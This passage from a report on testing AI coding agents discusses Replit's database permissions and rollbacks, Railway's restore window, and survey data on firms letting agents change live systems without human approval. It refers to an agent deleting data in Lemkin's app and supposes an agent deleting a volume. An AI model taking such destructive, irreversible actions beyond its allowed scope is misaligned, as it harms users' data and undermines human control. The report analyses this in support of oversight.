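Replit's agent can currently edit the development database but can only read a copy of the live one, according to Replit's *Development and production*. This restriction would have stopped the command in Lemkin's case. But when the user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to the live database, including any deletions of tables and columns. A test that ended before publication would therefore miss a harmful deletion.

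The right answer about recovery has changed too. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* explains that an ordinary rollback now leaves databases unchanged unless the user chooses to include the development database, and that the live database has a separate restore function. An agent would now be right to tell a user that an ordinary rollback would not restore live data. The tester has to update the answer key whenever the product changes.

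Reversible actions also have time limits, so someone has to learn of the error in time to undo it. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 pm on Friday and nobody finds out until 9 am on Monday, 63 hours have passed and Railway's 48-hour window to restore it has closed.

### Letting agents change live systems without approval

Human approval before each change would have given both companies a chance to stop the deletion. An automated policy check, like the one tested on the airline agent, might have caught it with less human effort. Many firms want to rely on automated checks alone, but a survey by the technology site VentureBeat suggests that fewer were planning to in August 2026 than in July. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents either already allowed some changes to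 live systems on automated test results alone (32%) or were working towards it within a year (24%), down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents. The 56% is therefore based on about 118 people, which would give a margin of error of about nine points in a random sample. This sample was not random, because respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The two surveys also questioned different groups, and the August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases. The share fell among those decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%, so their larger number does not explain the drop. The 19-point fall in one month could still partly reflect who happened to answer, and the survey did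 not establish why anyone had become more cautious.

The survey also found that, among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% knew of at least one agent or AI feature in the previous year that had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This is a share of respondents, not of releases, so one failure counts the same at a firm that released hundreds of features as at one that released two. Before a firm drops human approval, it should find out how many changes that passed its own automated checks later had to be reversed, and how long each reversal took.
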